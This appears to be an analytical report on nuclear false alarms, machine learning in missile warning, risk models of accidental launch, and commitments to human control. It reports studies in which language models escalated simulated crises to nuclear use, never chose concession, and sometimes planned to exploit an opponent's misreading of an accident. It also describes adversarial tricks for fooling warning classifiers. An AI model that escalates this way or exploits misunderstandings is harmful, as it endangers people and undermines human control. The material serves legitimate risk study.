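Labels on exercise data are easy to add, but they can fail in either direction. If a label is lost, a system that treats unlabelled data as real will mistake an exercise for an attack, while a system that accepts only data labelled as real will mistake an attack for an exercise. A hacker who can add an exercise label to genuine warnings could hide an attack without tampering with any sensors. The Hawaii recording carried two contradictory labels, and people in the same room believed different ones.

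A safer arrangement would let a label change what officers are told but never remove the data from their screens. If the message's error check also covered the label, it would detect accidental damage to the label. Neither measure would detect that someone had attached the wrong label.

Checking raw sensor data worked in November 1979 because the simulation entered the system after the sensors. It would work less well against a simulation injected at the radar, as in March 1980, or one that coincided with a real object, as in 1962. Officers who find nothing in the raw data may also mistake a real attack for an exercise if the attacker has disabled the sensors or the attack includes weapons that the sensors miss, such as stealthy cruise missiles. They can reduce this danger by confirming that the sensors are working before they rule out an attack, but that also takes time.

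Notifying the other side addresses the problem Able Archer raised. It might also have helped after the November 1979 alarm, which Soviet leaders apparently learned of from the American press. In *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter*, Brezhnev wrote of "extreme anxiety". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed this as "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, disagreed. He asked whether a similar Soviet alert that sent a dozen planes into the air wouldn't worry Americans, and complained of "complacency" about false alerts, which were not rare (State Department, 1979).

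The two countries could communicate by hotline, and a protocol signed in September 1976, which the National Security Archive published in 2022, updated their arrangements for sending emergency nuclear messages. But notice of an exercise helps only if the recipient trusts it. A government that plans to attack can announce an exercise first, as Egypt did, and a recipient that believes the notice will be slower to recognise the attack. Notice therefore works best when the recipient can check it, for instance by watching whether the forces stay within the limits stated in the notice.

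## Whether machine learning changes the trade-off

Machine learning produces software by fitting it to examples, so programmers do not have to write out every rule. This approach is attractive for missile warning because some of the worst false alarms came from things nobody had written a rule for, such as the moon rising in front of the Greenland radar in 1960. A program trained on decades of odd but harmless events might have recognised these causes.

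Such a program could do quite different jobs in the launch chain:

- It could classify sensor data as an attack or a harmless event. Good classification would make both false alarms and misses rarer, and bad classification could make either more common.
- It could advise the people who decide. Good advice could expose a false alarm, or persuade a leader who disbelieved a real warning. Bad advice could contribute to either launch error, especially if automation bias stops people from questioning it.
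- It could take the decision. A machine doesn't hesitate or die with the president, so failures to launch should become rarer, but nobody would be left to stop a false launch.

### Training without any real attacks

The best argument for a learned classifier is that it might get more information from existing sensors. In the earlier example with two bell curves, moving the average attack score from 4 to 6 made both errors about 17 times rarer. A classifier might achieve some of that improvement by using details that a fixed rule ignores, such as how a plume's brightness changes from second to second.

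No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so a classifier built to detect such an attack has no real examples to learn from. Satellites have recorded many harmless events, along with real plumes from missile tests and space launches, but an attack with hundreds of missiles at once, perhaps while the attacker jams the sensors, exists only in simulations. Engineers can therefore measure a classifier's false-alarm rate on real data, but they can measure its miss rate only on simulated attacks.

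Suppose a classifier misses 1 in 1,000 simulated attacks. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that a real attack would look unlike anything in the simulations, and that the classifier would miss half of such attacks. Its true miss rate is then about 5%, about 50 times the rate in testing. More simulations of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

Training on simulated data can work. *Threat determination for radiation detection from the Remote Sensing Laboratory* (2019) describes two classifiers, a linear model and a small neural network, that were trained on simulated radiation readings and performed well on measured ones. But the developers knew this only because they had real measurements. Missile warning is closer to the problem in *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026), a study of how to verify very small nuclear tests. The researchers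 did not expect data from real tests to be readily available for training.

If all the attacks in the training data are simulated and all the harmless events are real, the classifier may learn to tell simulated data from real data, because that is easier than telling attacks from harmless events. For instance, it might rely on simulated noise being slightly too regular. It would then tend to miss a real attack, which lacks that regularity, and to report an attack very confidently if exercise data leaked into the live system, as it did in November 1979. Engineers can reduce the problem by adding simulated missiles to real sensor recordings and by simulating harmless events too.

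### What a confident classifier knows

A simple classifier gives each event a score z and converts it to a probability of attack, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of 5 gives 99.3%, and a score of 10 gives 99.995%. But an event may get a high score because it is unlike anything in the training data, which makes the probability unreliable. Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a common type of neural network gives nearly certain answers for almost all inputs far enough from its training data.

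One remedy is a second program that flags unfamiliar data and refers it to people. This would help with a new kind of false alarm. But a mass nuclear attack would also be unfamiliar, so the system might stop giving a clear answer when leaders had the least time to work one out themselves.

Even on familiar data, an output of "99% probability of attack" can badly mislead a president who takes it at face value. If half the events in the training data were attacks, a well-calibrated 99% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. When the prior odds of an attack are one in a million, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of only about 1 in 10,000. If a crisis raises the prior odds to one in a thousand, the probability is about 9%. The correction is easy to calculate, but someone has to supply the prior odds, which depend on politics as much as on sensors.

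An opponent can also try to mislead a classifier. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make image classifiers mislabel it. Missile designers can't edit a satellite's pixels, but they might alter a missile's plume or choose a launch pattern so that the classifier labels the launch harmless, which would cause a miss. Someone who wanted a war between two other countries might try to cause a false alarm instead. Keeping the classifier secret makes such attacks harder, though Szegedy's team also found that other classifiers often mislabel the same altered picture.

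The strongest case for machine learning is a classifier that recognises known harmless causes of alarms, because engineers have real examples of those. It might label a patch of heat as resembling sunlight on cloud and leave the original data on the officer's screen. It would still add some risk of missing a real attack if an attacker could imitate the harmless pattern.

### More time for people, or less

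Faster processing could also give people longer to think. On Blair's timetable a president has about seven minutes to deliberate, so software that saved two minutes of assessment would add nearly 30% to the deliberation time.

Much of the delay is physical, though, because satellites and radars can't detect a missile before it comes into view. Faster software would save time mainly between the fourth and tenth minutes, when staff assess the warning and telephone advisers, and part of that time is spent finding people.

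Others expect the opposite. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reported a warning at a disarmament forum that artificial intelligence in defence systems could leave leaders less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis. Both predictions could be right, because quicker assessment gives a leader more time only if the deadline stays the same. If the other side's forces also move faster, or commanders come to expect an answer sooner, the gain may disappear. A leader could use any extra minutes to wait for radar data, which would make a false launch less likely, but that is a policy choice.

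### Language models in simulated crises

Most experiments that bear on machine advice use language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from very large collections of text. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three of them (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a competition for resources and a crisis in which each side feared a first strike.

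On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne gave the models verbal descriptions of 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without numbers to show which were more extreme.

The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

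| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of a strategic strike or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages in the last column are hard to interpret. They fit 14 appearances per model, if each model's game against itself counts as two, so all-out war happened once for Gemini and twice for GPT-5.2. Payne writes that Gemini chose it deliberately, while GPT-5.2 chose lesser nuclear actions that the game then replaced with more extreme ones, under a rule that introduced occasional random accidents. In some footnotes, however, he writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war.

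No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour a great deal. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline in these games was a final turn, after which a losing side had lost for good, so the result may be less worrying than it looks for a decision that has to be made in minutes. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the rest of the scenario.

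### How stable the answers are

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) used a much simpler test on a much larger scale. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave every prompt to each of eight American and Chinese models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

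In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation (58%).

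These rates are far lower than in Payne's games, but the two studies measured different things. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single choice, while a game lasting dozens of turns gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon, and each move can provoke the next.

Their more useful result for anyone thinking of asking a model for advice is how often the answers changed. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, although at least four agreed on 67%. Some disagreement was to be expected, because the researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows random variation. Not all of the disagreement was about nuclear weapons. In one example, Llama recommended a conventional threat four times and conventional force once.

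A government could ask the model many times and take the most common answer. This would reduce random variation but would not remove a bias that every run shares. Some influences on the answers would be hard to defend in a launch decision. For example, Touchent, cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

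Earlier studies had similar findings. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had models run invented countries, and most of them escalated. The escalation was often sudden and followed no reliable pattern, and in rare cases it led to the use of nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that included no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

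The tendency to escalate may be fairly easy to change. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes two simple interventions that, without retraining, substantially reduced escalation in a wargame from an earlier study. This is encouraging for a government that wants cautious advice, but a careless or malicious change to the instructions might also make the advice more aggressive.

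### What a crisis game can't test

None of these experiments measured false launch or failure to launch. Both errors depend on whether an attack is under way, and the models never had to judge that from doubtful sensor data. When a model in Payne's games used a nuclear weapon, it chose to escalate a conflict that was real within the game. Jensen and colleagues' scenarios have no correct answers, so a model's recommendation to make a nuclear threat could not be counted as an error.

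Payne's accident rule comes closest to a false alarm. The side that suffered the accident was told it was unintended, but the opponent saw only the action. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and the affected model sometimes planned to exploit the misunderstanding instead of correcting it. The opponent was still reacting to a real action, whereas an officer facing a false alarm has to decide whether anything happened at all.

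The small number of games also limits what anyone can conclude. Claude never reached all-out war in 14 appearances, but if those were independent trials, a true rate as high as 19% would be consistent with that record. And Payne had told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so part of what looks like a model's temperament may come from the role it was assigned.

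A more direct test would give a model a series of warning reports, some from realistic simulated attacks and some from false alarms, and count both kinds of error. The false alarms would have to be new, because the models' training data probably included accounts of Petrov and the 1979 test data, and a model could recognise those cases without being able to judge an unfamiliar one. Models may also have learned that reports of nuclear attack always turn out to be false, which has been true so far but would lead them to dismiss a real attack.

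### Letting the machine decide

Unlike a classifier or an adviser, a machine that makes the launch decision itself could still act if the president were killed. It might also deter better. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automation can be more credible because people have less control over them. If so, automation might prevent some attacks, provided the other side knew about it and believed it.

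Removing the person also removes whatever that person contributed. In the earlier example, a person rejected 99% of false alarms. To avoid increasing false launches without that person, the machine would need a false-alarm rate 100 times lower than that of the system it replaced, while missing no more attacks. A machine might achieve this, but no feasible test could confirm that it had.

### What governments have promised

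The main public commitments to human control concern this last use, but their wording varies. In its 2022 nuclear posture review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Congress later adopted a narrower principle in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, which states as US policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action in executing a president's decision. An administration can drop the review's commitment on its own but needs Congress to repeal the statutory one.

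Other commitments came through diplomacy. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) quotes the US-China statement of November 2024 and a joint position of France and Britain, and makes further demands.

| Commitment | What it calls for | Does it cover machine advice? |
|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decision | Yes, but it allows such advice if people are involved |
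| US-China statement, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence authorization act, fiscal 2025 | Human action in executing the president's decision | No |
| French and British position | Human control and involvement in informing and executing the decision | Yes, on the same terms as the US review |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Human control and oversight of command, control and communications systems | Only through the general demand for oversight |

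None of these texts bans a learned classifier or a language model that recommends a launch. The American, French and British wording about "informing" a decision comes closest to regulating them, but does not specify what the person has to do. An officer who reads out a machine's assessment to the president is involved in informing the president, even if the officer cannot check it.

The texts are also unclear about decisions made in advance. Under the 2019 proposal for an automated American system, a machine would choose among responses that the president had already approved. Supporters could argue that this satisfied the US-China statement because a human had made the decision. The proposal is harder to reconcile with resolution 80/23, which urges nuclear-armed states to declare that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

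### The votes at the United Nations

Resolution 80/23 is a non-binding recommendation. Mexico proposed it, and the Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among the nine against, according to the United Nations record. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

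Three governments that had promised human control voted against a resolution demanding it, but the resolution covers much more than the decision to launch. It applies to whole command and communications systems, and it asks states to publish their policies and report on how they carry them out. The United States also distrusted the process. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's complaint that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime". Russia also opposed the companion resolution, but Britain and France did not, which suggests that those two objected to the nuclear resolution in particular.

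The companion resolution led to talks in Geneva in June 2026, which *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes as the first such meeting under UN auspices. The Assembly returned to the nuclear question that autumn. In October, India endorsed the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026). Mexico's foreign minister was still promoting his country's initiative in November, as *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (La Razón, 2026) reported.

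In December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons went further, warning about AI in early-warning systems, where a classifier would be used, and calling on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine of those states boycotted the conference.

Russia's position is the hardest to determine. Jensen and colleagues count it among the seven nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, that have said "in some form" that humans will remain in control. Its vote against resolution 80/23 is weak evidence that it plans otherwise, since the United States, Britain and France also voted against it. Perimeter could also be consistent with such a promise if officers in the bunker still make the final decision. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether Russia, or any other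 state, had replaced those officers with software.

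## How often each error should be expected

No country has ever fired nuclear missiles on a false alarm or failed to answer a real nuclear missile attack, so any estimate of how often these errors will happen has to start from milder events. The best public figures are counts of the conferences that American duty officers held when their sensors picked something up. Hart and Goldwater published some of them in 1980, and Marsh printed a longer series from NORAD:

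| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Display conferences about possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

### What the counts measure

Routine conferences dealt with events other than threatening or ambiguous missile launches. Officers held 3,815 of them in 1980, including 2,159 in the first half of the year. According to Hart and Goldwater, every one followed either a physical event that a sensor had detected or a change to the sensors. Repositioning a sensor could therefore add to the total even if nothing had looked like an attack.

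The conferences about possible threats (78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980) come closer to a count of false alarms, because officers called them when a detection indicated a possible threat to North America. But the number of conferences also depends on how many missiles other countries test and how cautious the rules are. It rose sixfold between 1977 and 1983, and Marsh attributed this to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new Joint Chiefs of Staff criteria for holding a conference.

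None of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and early 1980 led to a missile attack conference with the president, so they were not four near-launches. The March 1980 conference concerned real Soviet missiles on a training exercise, and the duty officer convened the June 1980 conference to end the incident.

The zero counts of threat assessment conferences after 1980 are encouraging, but they may partly reflect a change in procedure. Marsh wrote that by 1985 NORAD's commander would probably stop the process if the sensor sites reported nothing. Some alarms that would have led to a conference in 1980 would then not have led to one.

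People who quote much larger totals are usually counting something else. A note in *Let's go No-LOW* cites a count of 20,784 "false indications of missile attacks" from 1977 through 1984, from the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group. The routine conferences in Marsh's table add up to 17,796 by the end of 1983, leaving 2,988 for 1984, which is typical for one year. The total appears to be a count of routine conferences, which by definition were not about threatening launches. The same note says that more than 5% of the indications, or at least 1,040, needed a second look. The table shows 999 conferences about possible threats up to 1983, so this smaller group is probably the relevant one.

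There are no comparable figures for later decades. Barrett and colleagues wrote in 2013 that NORAD had chosen not to release false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. Global Zero, which campaigns for nuclear disarmament, describes such alarms as common in its article *Nuclear False Alarms* but concedes that their exact frequency is hard to know. The article's main example is an alarm at Ramstein Air Base in Germany, which staff cancelled when they realised the missiles were part of a planned Russian exercise. The sensors had detected real missiles, so whether this counts as a false alarm depends on the definition.

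### Alarms that run out of time

A model that estimates the number of false launches from the number of alarms must include an assumption about how people respond to an alarm. Bereanu (1983) argued in *Self-Activation of the World Nuclear Weapons System* that two rival arsenals in an arms race evolve into a single stockpile that sets itself off at random. As Marsh describes Bereanu's model, an alarm in the American warning system triggers the American launch system, which triggers the Soviet warning system and, in turn, the Soviet launch system.

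If every step from warning to launch is automatic, accidental wars happen as often as false alarms, but they become 1,000 times rarer if people stop 999 of every 1,000 false alarms. Bereanu assumed that computers would take over more and more of the decisions, so he was describing where he thought the two countries were heading. Marsh objected that they had not reached that point, because people could still stop a false alarm from causing a launch.

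Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to model officers resolving alarms under a deadline. In their model, alarms arrive at random and officers take some time to resolve each one. If an alarm is still unresolved when the state must fire its silo missiles or lose them, the state launches.

There were 147 conferences about possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980, or about 98 a year. To illustrate such a model, suppose officers have 10 minutes to resolve each alarm, and the time they need follows an exponential distribution, so most alarms end quickly and a few take much longer. If the average is m minutes, the chance that an alarm lasts longer than t minutes is e^(−t/m). With an average of 1 minute, about 1 alarm in 22,000 outlasts the deadline, which gives 0.004 unresolved alarms a year, or one every 225 years. With an average of 2 minutes,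 about 1 in 150 does, which gives 0.7 a year.

| Average time to resolve an alarm | Unresolved per year, 10-minute deadline | Unresolved per year, 5-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.004 | 0.7 |
| 2 minutes | 0.7 | 8 |
| 3.5 minutes | 6 | 23 |

These figures show how strongly the result depends on the average time taken to resolve an alarm, which nobody outside the warning system knows. They are not estimates of the real rate. With a 10-minute deadline, raising that average from 1 minute to 2 makes unresolved alarms about 150 times more common, while doubling the number of alarms only doubles them. The number of conferences, whose rise worried people in the 1980s, therefore matters less than the resolution time.

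The number of alarms left unresolved at the deadline depends more on the slowest alarms than on the average time. Suppose officers resolve nearly all alarms in 1 minute on average, but 1 in 1,000 is an unusual kind that takes 20 minutes on average. The overall average hardly changes, but with a 10-minute deadline the number of unresolved alarms rises from 0.004 to 0.06 a year. Barrett and colleagues, who also assumed exponential resolution times, acknowledged that they based this assumption mainly on mathematical reasoning, not data.

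The few known cases don't settle how long it takes on average to dismiss an alarm. By one account, NORAD needed eight minutes to dismiss the alarm of November 1979. An alarm that long should happen about once in 30 years if the average is 1 minute, and nearly twice a year if the average is 2 minutes. A single known case is weak evidence for either average.

The rule that unresolved alarms lead to launches is also doubtful. Barrett and colleagues drew on the work of Sennott and her co-authors to estimate that alarms most likely lasted 3.5 minutes on average. At that average, about 57 of the 999 alarms between 1977 and 1983 would have lasted more than 10 minutes. None led to a launch, so either officers resolved alarms faster than estimated, or leaders didn't treat an unresolved alarm as an attack. Marsh pointed out that delay can help, because if the predicted time of impact passes and nothing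 explodes, the officers know that the alarm was probably false.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott concluded in *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986) that if a country is set to launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. The illustration above can produce a similar figure. At 98 alarms a year, a 30-day crisis would include about eight. If alarms take an average of 2 minutes to resolve and the deadline is 5 minutes, the chance that at least one is still unresolved at the deadline is 48%. With a 10-minute deadline, it is 5%.

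Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often crises happen. If a crisis happens once every 50 years, their figure implies one such alarm a century, and a leader would still have to decide to act on the alarm.

### Marsh's estimates for two policies

Marsh thought Sennott and Crissey defined a false alarm too broadly, and so used only the six threat assessment conferences to calculate a waiting time for each of two policies.

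Under launch on warning, which for her meant firing on one type of sensor, a single false alarm could be enough to start a war. Six alarms in six years is one a year, so she gave one year as the shortest expected wait for an accidental war. (Her table covers seven years, which makes little difference.) That figure measures how often a president might have to decide whether to fire, not how often he would. She says the alarm would have to last long enough to convince him to fire on a low-confidence report.

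Marsh defined launch under attack as firing only once both types of sensor agreed, so an accidental launch would require two overlapping false alarms. She assumed that an alarm about land-based missiles could last up to 30 minutes and that sending and carrying out the order took 3 minutes. The second alarm would therefore have to start within 27 minutes of the first. If alarms arrive independently at a rate of one a year, the chance of that is about 27 minutes out of the 525,600 in a year, or 0.00005. The inverse gives an expected wait of at least 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, the window is 9 minutes and the wait is 58,400 years. Marsh concluded that under this policy the United States "will probably never accidentally launch a retaliatory strike" if the false-alarm rate stayed the same.

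She presented 19,467 years as a lower bound because she had counted any two alarms, including two from the same type of sensor, but it is a lower bound only if the alarms are independent. If 1 in 100 of her yearly alarms had a cause that affected both types of sensor, a double alarm would come about once a century. The wait could be close to 19,467 years only if shared causes accounted for no more than about 1 alarm in 20,000, and a sample of six is too small to establish that.

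The sample itself is a reason for doubt. One of the six alarms came from the Soviet missiles of March 1980, and both infrared satellites and radars can detect a real missile. Marsh also wrote that in every case the sensor site had no sign of a launch, but Hart and Goldwater record that in October 1979 the radar itself reported a launch and an impact.

Marsh also did not calculate the probability of a failure to launch under either policy. Waiting for radar makes a false launch very rare in her model, but it can use up all the time available in a submarine attack.

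Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, asked which policy for responding to an attack best suits a country's warning system. They built a reliability model of the American command network and considered four policies, including launch on impact, launch on attack assessment and launch under attack. They reasoned that the choice depends partly on how reliable the network's information is. Their question seems better than asking whether accidental war is likely in general, because poor sensors may make an otherwise sensible policy reckless.

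### From 0.02% to 7% a year

The fullest public model is the one that Barrett and colleagues published in 2013. They used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident down into the events and failures that must combine to cause it. They then ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges such as these:

- The chance of a crisis between the United States and Russia is between 0 and 6% a year, most likely 2%, and a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days.
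- Alarms occur at the American rates of 1977 to 1983, in both countries and in every year since.
- Officers resolve an alarm in 1 to 6 minutes on average, most likely 3.5.
- If a mistaken report reaches the leader during a crisis, the chance that he launches is anywhere from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely.

The model gives these probabilities that either country will launch by mistake in a given year:

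| Assumption | Median | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mistaken launch can happen at any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| A mistaken launch can happen only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

The ranges are very wide. If the annual risk stayed constant for 50 years, the range in the first row would mean a total risk of 1% to 97%.

The estimates for calm periods depend heavily on how the model handles events that have never happened. If something has happened in none of n opportunities, Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then update on the record. The average estimate is then 1 ÷ (n + 2). They count only one opportunity for a leader to launch in calm times, Yeltsin's response to the Norwegian rocket in 1995, so the average estimate is a one in three chance that a leader who receives such a report will fire. That looks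 high for a time when nobody expects an attack, and they say the method's shortcomings may be most obvious in this part of the model.

They apply the same rule to the chance that a threat assessment conference leads to one with the leader. Suppose a country has held one threat assessment conference a year for 37 years and none has gone further. Each new one then has a 1 in 39 chance of doing so, or about 2.6% a year. If the country has held two a year, each has a 1 in 76 chance, which is also about 2.6% a year. Halving the number of alarms therefore hardly changes the estimated risk, an effect Barrett and colleagues noticed when they varied the alarm rate. For calm periods, then, the estimate depends less on how the sensors behave than on the length of the record and the starting assumption that every probability is equally likely.

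They recommend paying more attention to ranges and trends than to specific values. The model is more useful for comparing remedies than for giving exact figures. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If both took their forces off alert half the time, and neither could tell when the other had done so, it would fall to 0.5%.

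This comparison leaves out failure to launch, although a country whose forces are off alert half the time has a one in two chance of being unable to reply promptly to a surprise attack. Moving submarines away gives leaders more time to assess any alarm, true or false, so it should make both errors rarer if the submarines stay away. But Barrett and colleagues warn that one side could exploit the other's trust and use its submarines for a surprise attack at short range.

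### What a clean record proves

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have never made a false launch. Unlike the record of false alarms, this record is complete, because nobody could have kept a launch secret. Each country has had missiles and a warning system for about 60 years, for a combined total of roughly 120 system-years.

A period without failures rules out, with 95% confidence, any annual failure rate above about 3 divided by the number of years. The record of 120 system-years without a false launch therefore rules out rates above about 2.5% a year per system, but is consistent with any lower rate. For the two countries together, the limit is about 5% a year, or one false launch every 20 years.

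The record is weak evidence for choosing between rates below that limit. If the true rate were 1% per system, there would still be a 30% chance of a clean record. At 0.1% the chance would be 89%, and at 0.01% it would be 99%. Someone who thought 1% and 0.1% equally plausible before seeing the record should favour 0.1% by about three to one afterwards, but the record gives almost no reason to prefer 0.01% to 0.1%.

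Barrett and colleagues used the same reasoning to check their model. They counted 37 years from 1975, treated the two countries as one system and found an upper limit of 8% a year. Their averages of 1% and 2% fall below this limit, but so would an estimate a thousand times lower.

The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but a false launch is probably much more likely in a crisis. Nearly all of the record without a false launch comes from periods when leaders had little reason to believe an alarm. During the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet forces were both on heightened alert for about 30 days, or 0.16 system-years for the two systems combined. The absence of a false launch during those 30 days rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 18 a year per system, or one every three weeks.

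Because they lack events to count, analysts estimate the probability of each step that would lead to one. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes how engineers use this method for nuclear power plants and spaceflight, and says that applying it fully to nuclear deterrence would need significant further research. One difficulty is that the result depends on how often leaders would launch in response to a severe false alarm, and there is no data on that. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a crisis each year, and a 50% chance that a crisis produces such an alarm. The risk of a false launch is then 0.1% a year if leaders would launch on 10% of these alarms, and 0.9% if they would launch on 90%.

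Broader estimates of nuclear war include causes other than false launch, so they don't give the rate of false launch. Barrett and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Hellman that deterrence fails at a rate of about 1% a year from all causes. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, put the probability of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50%, which is also about 1% a year if the risk was constant. Lundgren included crises that lead directly to nuclear war and conventional wars that turn nuclear, as well as accidents and misperceptions.

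### Why nobody can count failures to launch

The record contains thousands of harmless events that could have caused the warning system to raise a false alarm, but no nuclear missile attacks that it could have missed. With no attacks to count (n = 0), the rule that Barrett and colleagues used gives an average estimate of 50% for the probability of missing one, with a range from 0 to 100%, which is the assumption they started with.

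The lack of attacks limits the expected rate of failures to launch, which can't be more common than attacks. By the same arithmetic as for false launches, 120 system-years without an attack suggest a rate of attack below about 2.5% a year for each country. But that limit might not hold if a country changed its launch policy, because the rate of attack might change too.

There is some evidence about parts of the chain. Barrett and colleagues mention that on 23 October 2010 controllers lost communication with 50 American land-based missiles for 45 minutes, longer than a Russian missile takes to arrive. They cite this as a sign that nuclear operations still produce surprising errors, but it is better evidence about failure to launch than about false launch. Even then, it may still have been possible to fire the missiles, because crews in aircraft can also launch them. Marsh describes a model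 by Morawski and Blair, at the Brookings Institution, that simulated the American command network under four kinds of damage to examine whether it could still retaliate. Such a model can show which links matter most, but its results depend on an assumption about how much damage an attack would do.

The choice of policy depends heavily on the rate of real attacks, which is unknown. Suppose prompt launch adds a 0.1% chance of a false launch each year, and waiting would prevent a reply in a fifth of real attacks. If an attack comes once in 200 years, the two policies cause equal numbers of errors on average. If an attack comes once in 2,000 years, prompt launch causes ten false launches for every failure to launch it prevents. The record since 1945 does not distinguish between these two attack rates.

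In public debate, critics of prompt launch can cite false alarms with dates, faulty parts and named officers, while its defenders have to describe attacks that never happened. The models are also one-sided. Bereanu, Sennott and Crissey, and Barrett and colleagues all estimated the risk of accidental war, so in their work a measure that makes a launch harder counts as a gain with no drawback. But defenders can credit the absence of attacks to prompt launch, and nobody can test that claim by rerunning the Cold War without the policy.

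The bias probably runs the other way within the armed forces, because commanders can measure every delay in a launch drill, while an officer can serve for years without having to reject a serious false alarm.
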